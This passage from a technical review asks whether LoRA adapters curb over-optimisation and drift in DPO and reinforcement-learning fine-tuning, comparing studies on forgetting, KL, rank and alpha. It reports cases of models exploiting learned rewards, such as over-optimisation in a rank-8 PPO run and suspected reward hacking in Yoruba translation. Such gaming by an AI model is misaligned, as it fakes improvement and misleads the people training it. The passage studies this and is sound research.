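Separating these cases requires plotting quality against drift for each kind of training, using checkpoints from throughout both runs and the same prompts. If the curves coincide, a second plot of drift against training steps is needed to test whether the adapter puts a ceiling on drift or only slows it. Drift levelling off at the end of a single run is weak evidence for a ceiling, because many training schedules reduce the learning rate towards zero and DPO's gradient shrinks as the lead grows. Drift can level off with full fine-tuning for the same reasons. The evidence would be convincing if drift still levelled off at about the same point with longer training and higher learning rates. Low rank alone also gives no obvious reason to expect a ceiling, since a low-rank update can be arbitrarily large.

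Nguyen and colleagues' variant of DPO does limit how far the model drifts from the reference model. It weights each pair by how likely its answers are under the current model compared with the reference model. As the model drifts and the answers in the dataset become unlikely, the weights shrink and training nearly stops. At a beta of 0.01, $d$ settled at about 5.5 and quality did not decline.

Evidence for a better path requires two runs that cover the same range of drift, ideally extending beyond the peak. Near the peak, quality changes too little to reveal much. In the example, it stays within 4% of its maximum from $d = 2$ to $d = 3.5$. A win rate near 50% based on 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so noise could easily hide a difference of that size.

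Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison between variants of DPO in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Gemma 2 2B with four values of beta and plotted win rates against KL. Their own method, which adjusts beta for each pair, reached a higher best win rate than DPO. TR-DPO, which keeps updating the reference model during training, drifted further than either and had a lower win rate than their method at equal KL. In a separate test with an 8B Llama 3 model, TR-DPO had a higher raw win rate than their method on AlpacaEval 2, at about 47% against 44.9%. The two tests used different models and data, so drift may not explain the reversal, and we can't tell from the final score alone whether it does.

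Limiting drift does not always improve the path, either. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the model had drifted. The penalty acted much like early stopping, ending runs earlier on the same curve. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Still, given this result for an explicit penalty on drift, the claim that LoRA improves the path needs its own evidence.

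Comparing models at equal drift is also imperfect. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised, because some changes to a model increase KL without affecting quality. They found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than picking the best of several sampled answers, for both the improvement and the later decline. If full fine-tuning increases KL in this way and an adapter does not, the adapter's curve will be compressed to the left, so it will look better at low drift and worse at high drift, with a peak of the same height. Anyone claiming that adapters offer a better path should therefore also show that they reach a higher peak.

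## The case that adapters protect: learning less and forgetting less

The idea that adapters protect a model comes largely from research on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. In this kind of training, a model usually loses less of its earlier ability with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, though the difference depends on the subject and the learning rate. This result concerns forgetting, so it supports the claim that adapters protect against over-optimisation in DPO only to the extent that the two kinds of training go wrong in similar ways.

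### More rank, more learning, more forgetting

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known comparison in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, with separate runs for continued pre-training and instruction fine-tuning. The continued pre-training used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python files from GitHub or mathematical web pages. The instruction fine-tuning ran for up to 16 epochs on question-answer pairs, about 110,000 for programming and 395,000 for mathematics. The LoRA runs put adapters on every matrix in the transformer layers, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Alpha was always twice the rank, which kept the multiplier on the correction constant.

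To measure learning, they used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The table gives the results after training on 20 billion tokens of raw text.

| Training method | Code: problems solved | Code: retained ability | Maths: problems solved | Maths: retained ability |
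|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.162 | 0.635 | 0.158 | 0.637 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.196 | 0.626 | 0.163 | 0.627 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.224 | 0.617 | 0.202 | 0.616 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.263 | 0.545 | 0.293 | 0.618 |

In the paper's code experiments, each increase in LoRA rank led to more learning and more forgetting, and full fine-tuning led to the most of both. At rank 256, LoRA needed all 20 billion training tokens to solve about as many problems as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion.

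On mathematics, the rank-256 adapter forgot as much as full fine-tuning and solved about 30% fewer problems. Full fine-tuning probably caused so little forgetting here because the training data, mathematical web pages, consist mostly of ordinary English. Biderman and colleagues saw less forgetting on these pages than on any of their other three datasets.

In the code runs, both methods used the same learning rate, although LoRA usually does best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. LoRA may therefore have forgotten less partly because it trained more slowly.

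Instruction fine-tuning on code caused more forgetting. After 16 epochs, the score for retained ability had fallen to 0.414 with full fine-tuning, 0.517 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.609 with LoRA at rank 16.

### Comparing at equal learning

A model that changes less will forget less, as Biderman and colleagues point out, so LoRA is useful protection only if it forgets less than full fine-tuning for the same amount learned. DPO runs need to be compared at equal drift for the same reason, and the published checkpoints allow a similar comparison here. The table below pairs LoRA at rank 256 with a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that either solved about as many problems (the two code rows) or retained about as much (the two mathematics rows).

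| Data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 20B tokens: solved 0.224, retained 0.617 | 4B tokens: solved 0.218, retained 0.599 |
| Code, questions | 4 epochs: solved 0.498, retained 0.631 | 8 epochs: solved 0.497, retained 0.446 |
| Maths, raw text | 20B tokens: solved 0.202, retained 0.616 | 20B tokens: solved 0.293, retained 0.618 |
| Maths, questions | 4 epochs: solved 0.625, retained 0.599 | 2 epochs: solved 0.641, retained 0.599 |

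In the first row, the gap in retained ability is 0.018, compared with 0.072 at equal training length. About three quarters of LoRA's apparent advantage on raw code therefore came from learning less.

The second row is the study's best evidence for protection. Both models solved half the problems, but the fully fine-tuned one had lost far more of its earlier ability. The match is still imperfect, because when Biderman and colleagues sampled answers with more randomness, full fine-tuning solved more problems at the first attempt than the rank-256 adapter did after the same four epochs.

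In mathematics, full fine-tuning learned more for the same amount of forgetting. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning can for mathematics, and that it is hard to say whether the two methods differ fundamentally.

In a comparison closer to the way people use DPO, their appendix reports training the same model on Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 examples of conversation, mathematics, code and other tasks. Chat quality, as GPT-4 scored it on MT-Bench, was about the same for every method. On this broad chat data, LoRA retained more than full fine-tuning only after longer training. After two epochs, full fine-tuning was slightly ahead on retention, at 0.660 against 0.649–0.653 for LoRA, but after six epochs it was behind, at 0.621 against 0.629–0.657.

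Biderman and colleagues also compared LoRA as a regulariser with weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, and with attention dropout, which randomly switches off some attention connections. On the programming questions, models trained with either method forgot about as much as with full fine-tuning alone, whereas LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot much less. Weight decay isn't a very strong baseline here, because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pre-trained values.

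They also drew 50 answers to each HumanEval problem and counted how many were distinct. Full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct answers than the base model, and LoRA fell in between. This count is the study's closest measure of drift, because it is based on what the model writes on the kind of task it was trained for. It is crude, though, since two programs that differ only in a variable name count as distinct. Biderman and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that LoRA might even replace a KL penalty, but they did not measure KL.

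### Equal fit and intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. In the October 2025 version, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar accuracy. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and LoRA scored between 86.8% and 87.4% at ranks from 1 to 64. They measured forgetting by how well each model still predicted a sample of its pre-training text. LoRA had forgotten less after training on each of the six tasks, so a poorer fit cannot be the whole explanation.

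They also found that this advantage can disappear. When they varied the learning rate on MNLI at rank 8, the runs ended with similar accuracy but very different amounts of forgetting, and at high learning rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing alpha at 8, instead of raising it with the rank, left accuracy about the same but made forgetting much worse.

Their explanation rests on the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

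$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece takes the component of the layer's input along the singular vector $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along the singular vector $u_i$. The pieces with the largest singular values dominate what the matrix does.

Shuttleworth and colleagues took the ten largest pieces of each fine-tuned matrix and compared their singular vectors with those of the original matrix. After full fine-tuning, nearly every one had a close counterpart in the original. After LoRA, some had none. They call such a vector an **intruder dimension**. A singular vector $y$ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every singular vector $x_i$ of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold $\epsilon$:

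$$\max_i\, |\cos(y, x_i)| < \epsilon$$

In a space with many dimensions, a vector can have a low cosine similarity with every vector in a set that spans the space. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them.

Low rank makes intruders likely because LoRA has to fit the whole correction into a few directions. If one of those directions is new to the matrix and the correction along it is large enough, it becomes one of the dominant pieces. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over many directions, each with a small effect. In Llama-2-7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders at ranks up to 256 but none in a mathematics adapter of rank 2,048.

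In the RoBERTa runs, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with test accuracy. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. More training or a higher learning rate could produce both intruders and forgetting, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also intervened. They took the largest intruder in each matrix and rescaled it after training:

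$$W_\lambda = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\, u v^\top$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, $\Delta W$ is LoRA's correction, and $\sigma$, $u$ and $v$ are the intruder's singular value and singular vectors. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 shrinks the intruder, until it is gone at $\lambda = 0$. For a mathematics adapter of rank 256, setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking an original singular vector of similar size instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting.

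The repair lowers accuracy more at commonly used ranks. For the rank-16 mathematics adapter, the same setting removed 46.5% of the forgetting but reduced test accuracy by 15%. A gentler $\lambda$ of 0.7 removed 28.2% of the forgetting and reduced test accuracy by 2.7%.

LoRA often forgets less than full fine-tuning overall, but its low rank also creates a kind of damage that full fine-tuning mostly avoids, and this damage can build up. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks did worst. Preference training often follows a supervised stage, and some developers repeat DPO over several rounds, so a pipeline that merges an adapter after each stage could have the same problem. The experiment used a small model and classification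 tasks, though, so it is only a reason to check for this problem in DPO.

### The 2026 comparisons

In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared LoRA with five other ways of training a small number of parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples each of mathematics and code, and taught an image generator to draw a particular cat. They tuned the learning rate for each method, kept the number of trainable parameters about the same, and ran each method with three random seeds. For the language models, they measured forgetting as the rise in average loss per token on 200 Wikipedia articles.

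LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings: four of the six in mathematics, both in coding and three of the four with images. Its task scores remained competitive. LoRA still forgot least in 8 of the 12 settings when Li and colleagues chose learning rates on two seeds and measured forgetting on the third.

The study had no full fine-tuning runs, so it cannot show that adapters in general protect a model. It does show that having few trainable parameters is not enough to protect it. PiSSA has the same two thin matrices as LoRA but initialises them from the largest singular components of the pre-trained weights. On Llama at the middle size, PiSSA raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.152, compared with 0.037 for LoRA, and scored slightly lower on the mathematics test (70.0% against 71.7%).

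The smallest Qwen adapter, at rank 7, is one of the exceptions to the overall ranking. The tuning procedure selected a learning rate of 0.001 for it, but 0.00001 for the rank 14 adapter. The two scored almost the same on the mathematics test (83.1% and 83.2%), but the smaller one forgot about twelve times as much, the most of the six methods in that setting. Choosing a learning rate for task performance can therefore eliminate LoRA's advantage in forgetting without any sign of this in the task score.

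Li and colleagues' results also support part of the account based on singular vectors. For all six methods, restoring the dominant singular vectors to their pre-trained directions reduced forgetting more than restoring any other group. With LoRA, this lowered mathematics accuracy by 1 percentage point on Qwen and 27 points on Llama. The edit is much less targeted than shrinking one intruder per matrix, but the Llama result suggests that what a model learned and what it forgot can lie in the same directions.

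A result from November 2026 runs against the usual pattern. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, propose a way of choosing training examples that improve one skill without disturbing others. They mostly trained with LoRA, but in one medical question-answering experiment they also tried full fine-tuning:

| Training method | Medical test accuracy | Accuracy on other tests |
|---|---|---|
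| LoRA | 44.3% ± 1.4 | 36.8% ± 3.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 37.5% ± 3.9 | 38.9% ± 2.4 |

In Jung and colleagues' experiments, LoRA learned more and retained less than full fine-tuning, the reverse of what Biderman and colleagues found on code. The difference in retention is small compared with the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence. Jung and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.0002 for all their runs. That rate is unusually high for full fine-tuning and, if they used it there, might explain why full fine-tuning did so poorly on the medical test.

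They warn that higher accuracy on the other tests in the table does not establish that the model's output distribution drifted less, or that the model moved less from where it started. The warning applies to this whole line of research, and another of their experiments supports it. They trained a model on emotional-support conversations, using four ways of choosing the data, and measured both accuracy and KL on unrelated material. Their own method improved accuracy on the unrelated tests the most but also had the highest KL, at 0.391 against 0.317 for the lowest. Because accuracy rose, a test for forgetting would have missed this drift.

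### What carries over to DPO

LoRA keeps the pre-trained matrices frozen whatever the loss, including in DPO. But freezing them offers limited protection, because the model computes with the sum of the frozen matrix and the adapter's correction. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, point out that standard LoRA has no mechanism to stop the correction from interfering with what the frozen weights store. They add a penalty on changes to the adapter parameters that matter most for the model's earlier abilities, which suggests that low rank alone doesn't protect those abilities well enough.

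The assumption that updates are small also partly carries over to DPO. Preference training is often short, and the DPO runs that Rafailov and colleagues used to chart over-optimisation lasted one epoch. But a short DPO run may cause little forgetting for LoRA to prevent, since LoRA had no advantage in forgetting after two epochs on the Tülu chat data.

A small change in the weights can also be a large change in the answers. Jung and colleagues use a standard approximation to show why. If $\Delta\theta$ is the list of all weight changes, then for small changes

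$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $F$, known as the Fisher information, captures how strongly a change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities on a given set of prompts. In their two-dimensional toy example, one direction costs 25 times as much drift as the other. A step of length 0.1 gives a KL of 0.125 in the expensive direction and 0.005 in the cheap one. LoRA limits how many directions the correction to each matrix can use, but nothing in it favours the cheap ones.

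The approximation may also fail. Jung and colleagues consider it reasonable for supervised fine-tuning but warn that it might not hold for reinforcement learning, where updates can grow large. DPO can also move a model far from its starting point, and the LoRA runs by Song and colleagues ended well outside the range where it is safe to assume small changes.

The losses differ more than the updates do. Supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\log\pi(y|x)$ for each example answer $y$. If the example answers to a prompt follow a distribution $p$, the average loss is

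$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log \pi(y|x)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of the examples, does not depend on the model. Training therefore pulls the model towards a definite place, the distribution of the examples. If LoRA keeps the model from getting all the way there, the model ends up somewhere between its starting point and the examples, having learned less and probably forgotten less.

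DPO has no such endpoint, because its loss falls as the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers widens, and that gap has no limit. In supervised training, an answer with a log-probability of −40 can rise by at most 40, because no log-probability exceeds zero. In DPO, the log-probability of a rejected answer can fall from −38 to −400 while the loss keeps shrinking. Likelihood displacement also has no counterpart in supervised fine-tuning, which cannot lower its loss on an example by making that example less likely. Stopping partway is reassuring only if further training would lead to a good model, which may not be true of DPO.

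This difference may matter for adapters in particular. In the RoBERTa runs, intruder dimensions grew as training continued, and forgetting got worse even after test accuracy had stopped improving. A loss that always rewards a wider gap could keep the intruder dimensions growing. This is a conjecture, since Shuttleworth and colleagues did not train any models with DPO.

Finally, forgetting is weak evidence about exploitation. The three tests that Biderman and colleagues averaged are multiple-choice, and they score a model by the probabilities it gives to the listed options, without the model writing anything. A DPO run could double the length of every chat answer without changing those scores. In a milder case, the Llama 3 run by Song and colleagues, knowledge scores stayed steady while the MT-Bench score fell.

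The supervised experiments also did not include an obvious shortcut that LoRA could have avoided learning. Their training data consisted of texts to imitate, so learning less meant solving fewer real problems. Preference data can contain such shortcuts, but an adapter that learns less overall would protect against exploiting them only if it missed more of the shortcuts than of the real improvements. An experiment on forgetting cannot show whether it does.

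## The case that adapters protect: smaller drift at lower rank

Some researchers go beyond the work on forgetting and argue that LoRA limits drift itself, so a low-rank adapter could replace a KL penalty. Their evidence comes from reinforcement learning, mostly with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO samples answers from the model, makes high-scoring answers more likely, and clips each update to keep the model close to its own recent version. GRPO is a variant that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Outside language models, *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes LoRA as a structural regulariser for the networks that estimate future reward.

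### Removing the KL penalty

The claim goes back to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023). They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO, using rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices. They took their supervised starting model, a reward model trained on human preferences, and a fully fine-tuned PPO model for comparison from AlpacaFarm, an open-source framework. A pool of language models judged each model's answers to 805 instructions against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

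| Model | Penalty on drift | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | – | 37.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (AlpacaFarm) | KL, negative estimates set to zero | 46.7% |
| LoRA | KL, standard estimate | 46.7% |
| LoRA | KL, negative estimates set to zero | 47.5% |
| LoRA | None | 48.2% |
| LoRA | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |

Removing the penalty did not lower the win rate. Sun and colleagues suggested that LoRA acts as a regulariser because it leaves most of the network frozen, including the feed-forward layers. If so, which matrices get an adapter may matter more than the rank.

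Sun and colleagues could not test the idea properly because they lacked the hardware to run full fine-tuning without a penalty. Full fine-tuning might have done just as well without one. The table also doesn't show that LoRA is better than full fine-tuning, because the LoRA models had trained two and a half times as long. Their results are reported at 100 steps, while AlpacaFarm's model had trained for 20 PPO steps, equal to 40 in Sun and colleagues' set-up. AlpacaFarm reports that full fine-tuning did best between 20 and 80 of its steps, or 40 to 160 of Sun and colleagues'. LoRA's win rate levelled off at around 100, well inside that range.

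The scaling constant alpha mattered more than any of the penalties. Sun and colleagues set it to 64, which at rank 8 multiplies the correction by 8. Setting alpha to 1 lowered the win rate by about 6 points, roughly twice the gap between the best and worst LoRA results in the table.

Their drift measurements are less encouraging than their win rates. KL rose steadily during training whatever the penalty, and by step 180 it was about six times as high without a penalty as with the standard one. So the adapter did not limit drift well enough to replace the penalty, although the extra drift lowered the win rate only slightly during these runs.

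Across checkpoints from several set-ups, the win rate rose sharply with KL, was best between about 0.05 and 0.12 per token, and then fell. (At 0.12 per token, a 200-token answer has a total KL of 24.) The reward model's score kept rising roughly in line with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ until KL reached about 0.16 per token. So between 0.12 and 0.16, the training signal was still improving while answers were getting worse, which is over-optimisation with a rank-8 adapter. The range is narrow and the data pool several kinds of penalty, but Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall without adapters.

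A test of factual accuracy gives LoRA better support. Sun and colleagues had the models write short biographies and checked what share of the individual claims were true:

| Model | Claims that were true | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 39.7% | 121 |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 34.5% | 248 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 39.4% | 171 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 38.4% | 218 |

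The LoRA model without a penalty wrote biographies 80% longer than the starting model's, yet its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, compared with 5.2 points for full fine-tuning. That could mean the adapter learned the preferred style without damaging much else. But the comparison rests on one fully fine-tuned model that other people had trained, and the 80% increase in length suggests that an adapter doesn't keep a model from learning to write longer answers.

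*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, using the same reward model for both. On Reddit summaries, Google's PaLM 2 S won 87% of comparisons with a baseline after full fine-tuning, and between 84.2% and 86.5% with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 16. On a test of helpfulness, full fine-tuning scored 63.0%, rank 16 scored 61.3% and rank 1 scored 57.9%. LoRA took about as many steps to converge as full fine-tuning. If low ranks had prevented over-optimisation that occurred in full fine-tuning, they should have scored higher on these tasks, and they did not. However, every run included a KL penalty, so there may have been little over-optimisation to prevent.

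### Drift from rank 4 to rank 128

*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper by Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), includes the control that Sun and colleagues lacked. It reports results for three instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, trained on the GSM8K word problems. Each run lasted 300 steps with a batch size of 32 and a single random seed. The runs used adapters on all the linear layers, at six ranks from 4 to 128, with and without a KL penalty.

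In all three models, KL rose with rank. It stayed low at ranks up to 16 and was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above. Accuracy changed little. Without a penalty, going from rank 4 to rank 128 took Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 48.2% to 52.3%, Qwen's from 76.0% to 77.6% and Llama's from 68.2% to 68.0%. Removing the penalty changed average GSM8K accuracy by 1.5 points for Gemma and by 0.2 or less for the other two. Low rank therefore went with low drift, but the runs that drifted most were no worse than the rest, so these results don't show that low drift was beneficial.

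The comparison with full fine-tuning used Gemma alone:

| Training | KL penalty | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | No | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 3.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | No | Just below 4.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Yes | Just below 4.0 |

KL was about an order of magnitude lower in both LoRA runs than in the full fine-tuning runs throughout training. The explicit penalty lowered KL only modestly for either method. This is the clearest published case of an adapter restraining drift more than a KL penalty does.

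The comparison has an obvious weakness, since Rottman and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.000005, and verl's *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support*, a training library's guide, recommends a rate about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Even taken at face value, the collapse in the first row is not over-optimisation, because the reward fell to zero. That reward is the training signal, which looks healthy when a run over-optimises.

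### Testing the KL bound

Rottman and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why drift should grow with rank. They study a single layer that multiplies its input by $W_0 + BA$ and uses a sigmoid to turn each score into a probability. They train the adapter matrices $B$ and $A$ with plain gradient descent on yes-or-no labels.

The proof first bounds KL by the largest change in any output's log-probability. If that change is at most $m$, the KL is at most $m e^m$. A log-probability changes no faster than the score behind it, so the next task is to bound the change in scores. That depends on how large $A$ and $B$ are at the start and how far training can move them. Each step moves one matrix by an amount proportional to the size of the other, so their combined size can grow exponentially. Adding a standard estimate for the size of a random matrix gives, with high probability and apart from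 higher-order terms,

$$\mathrm{KL} \lesssim S e^{S}, \qquad S = C\,\big(2\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{k}\big)^2, \qquad C = \eta\sqrt{k}\,G\,t\,\big(1+\eta\sqrt{k}\,G\big)^t$$

Here $r$ is the rank, $d$ and $k$ are the dimensions of the weight matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the number of steps and $G$ is a limit on the size of the gradient.

The formula depends only weakly on the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the bracket is 132 at rank 4 and 150.6 at rank 128, so its square grows by a factor of 1.3. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, nearer the size in small models, the factor is 1.6. While $S$ is small, the bound grows by about the same factor as $S$, but the measured KL grew about tenfold between the low and high ranks.

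The exponential could close this gap only if the bound were too loose to be useful. For the larger matrix, a tenfold rise from rank 4 to rank 128 requires $S$ to be about 6.7 at rank 4, which makes the bound on KL about 5,700. Rottman and colleagues plot KLs on the order of 1 or less for their LoRA runs.

They rely more on an earlier line of the proof, which contains a factor of $\sqrt{r}$ that would be 5.7 times as large at rank 128 as at rank 4. But this factor is avoidable. It appears because they bound the length of a matrix times a vector using the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which can be up to $\sqrt{r}$ times its largest singular value. The largest singular value is enough to bound that length, so a tighter proof doesn't need the $\sqrt{r}$, and it does not appear in their final formula.

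The theorem also assumes that $B$ starts with random entries, whereas standard LoRA starts it at zero. With $B$ at zero, the bracket halves for a square matrix, and the effect of rank remains a factor of 1.3. A bigger problem is that $C$ grows faster than linearly with the number of steps, so the bound gives no reason to expect drift to level off, as a ceiling would require. With the experiments' learning rate, 300 steps and $G = 1$ (the largest gradient entry possible in this setting), $S$ is already about 1,800 at rank 4 for the larger matrix, which is so high that the bound permits practically any KL.

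Rottman and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They present the theorem as intuition rather than a quantitative prediction, say it holds only near the starting point, and note that drift could be much larger in a deep network than in one layer. Still, an upper bound that rises with rank does not by itself show that drift rises too, so the evidence for a link between rank and drift comes from the experiment.

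### Rank or alpha?

Rottman and colleagues do not say how they set alpha at each rank, and this could account for much of the rise in KL.

A rough calculation shows why. $B$ starts at zero, and on the first step Adam moves each of its entries by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. For an input the model has just trained on, the adapter's $r$ directions then push each output in the same direction, by similar amounts. LoRA multiplies their sum by $\alpha/r$. The total is therefore proportional to

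$$r \times \frac{\alpha}{r} = \alpha$$

If alpha is constant, the first step has about the same effect at every rank. If alpha instead rises in proportion to rank, as in the experiments by Biderman and colleagues, the first step at rank 128 has 32 times its effect at rank 4. KL grows with the square of a small change, so it would be about 1,000 times as high, and a plot of KL against rank would mostly show the effect of larger steps.

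Later steps are less predictable. Some researchers have found that the gradients reaching a LoRA adapter shrink as its rank increases. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that setting alpha to twice the rank or raising the learning rate can fix this. Either change will make a high-rank adapter learn more, and will probably increase drift.

In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) kept alpha and the learning rate fixed across ranks, which makes their comparison easier to interpret. They trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO on reasoning problems, for at most about 300 steps. They recorded the change in entropy rather than KL. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

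| LoRA rank | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | DeepScaleR 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.0% | −13.7% | −5.5% | +37.7% | −6.7% |
| 64 | −11.0% | −67.9% | −62.1% | −3.8% | −2.7% |
| 256 | −61.5% | −92.5% | −60.1% | −31.7% | −27.0% |

In four of the five models, entropy changed far more at rank 256 than at rank 8, even though the multiplier $\alpha/r$ was 32 times smaller. This suggests that rank has some effect of its own. However, entropy is only a partial substitute for KL, since a model can change what it writes without becoming more or less certain. Each run also used only one seed.

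Larger changes sometimes improved a model. DeepScaleR improved steadily at rank 256, and its best version scored 40.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 28.9%. Qwen2.5 Math's accuracy fell sharply at the same rank, and Qwen3 0.6B showed a similar pattern. Lower ranks mostly left those two models where they had started. This looks much like learning less and forgetting less, since a low rank protected some models from damage but also limited the improvement of DeepScaleR, which had the most to gain.

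### Collapse at high rank

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, reported a sharper failure. They trained the Qwen3 8B base model with GRPO on 5,399 hard mathematics problems, with no KL penalty and alpha fixed at 32. They used no supervised stage, so the model had to learn the answer format and the mathematics together.

| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
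| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning has no limit on rank, yet it did not collapse, which weakens any case for low-rank protection based on this table. It scored 77.3% with the same seed and averaged 73.2% over three seeds. Rottman and colleagues found the reverse, with full fine-tuning failing without a penalty and LoRA remaining stable up to rank 128. If instability simply grew with the number of directions in which a model can move, full fine-tuning should have done worst in both studies.

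Kazakov and Javat tried several remedies. Sampling more answers per problem did not fix the failure at rank 256. Larger batches made matters worse. Raising the batch size from 64 to 128 cut accuracy at rank 64 from 73.1% to 8.7%, and a second seed gave almost the same result. Larger batches also meant fewer updates, because each run made one pass through the problems. At a batch size of 256, accuracy stayed near zero throughout training for ranks 64, 128 and 256. In those runs, at least, the model never began to learn, which is a different failure from learning well and then going too far.

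Kazakov and Javat also measured how evenly each correction spread over its available directions. At rank 256, the correction behaved as if it had only about 18 directions of equal strength, but the rank-64 adapter worked with even fewer, about 14. They conclude that no threshold on this measure separates success from collapse.

The collapse is probably specific to one training recipe. Kazakov and Javat note that Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, and acknowledge that tuning the settings for each rank might move the boundary. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) found almost no effect of rank in a shorter experiment on easier problems. It combined rewards with imitation of another model and trained Qwen3 1.7B for 100 steps on GSM8K. The average reward was between 0.824 and 0.844 at every rank from 8 to 128.

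One side result from Kazakov and Javat does favour adapters. They tested their trained models on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions, which were not in the training data. LoRA at rank 16 scored 9.95% and full fine-tuning scored 1.35%, although the two had nearly equal accuracy on the kind of problem they were trained on. Learning as much while losing less elsewhere is what we would expect if adapters protect the model. The result needs repeating, because each method was run only once and the test had so few problems.

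### Checkable answers and flawed rewards

GRPO experiments on mathematics are a poor test of exploitation because a program can check the final answer, so a higher reward mostly reflects more problems solved. The rewards often include smaller bonuses for formatting, which a model could game. Preference data are less reliable, because a model can fit them better without writing better answers. Rottman and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that an adapter can keep training stable, but little evidence about what it would do with a signal that rewards the wrong thing.

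The experiments with learned rewards are more relevant here. Sun and colleagues' model over-optimised at rank 8. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) give a smaller example from translation in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*. They trained translation models with GRPO and rank-16 adapters, using two neural networks to score translations without a human reference. Quality improved on all 13 languages by their main measure, which compares a translation's characters with those of a reference. But the larger model gained only 0.12 points on Yoruba, and an independent neural measure of quality fell by 0.006. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking. One of their two scoring networks was also less reliable on Yoruba, so the model may have exploited a weakness in the reward despite the adapter, though the drop is too small to be conclusive.

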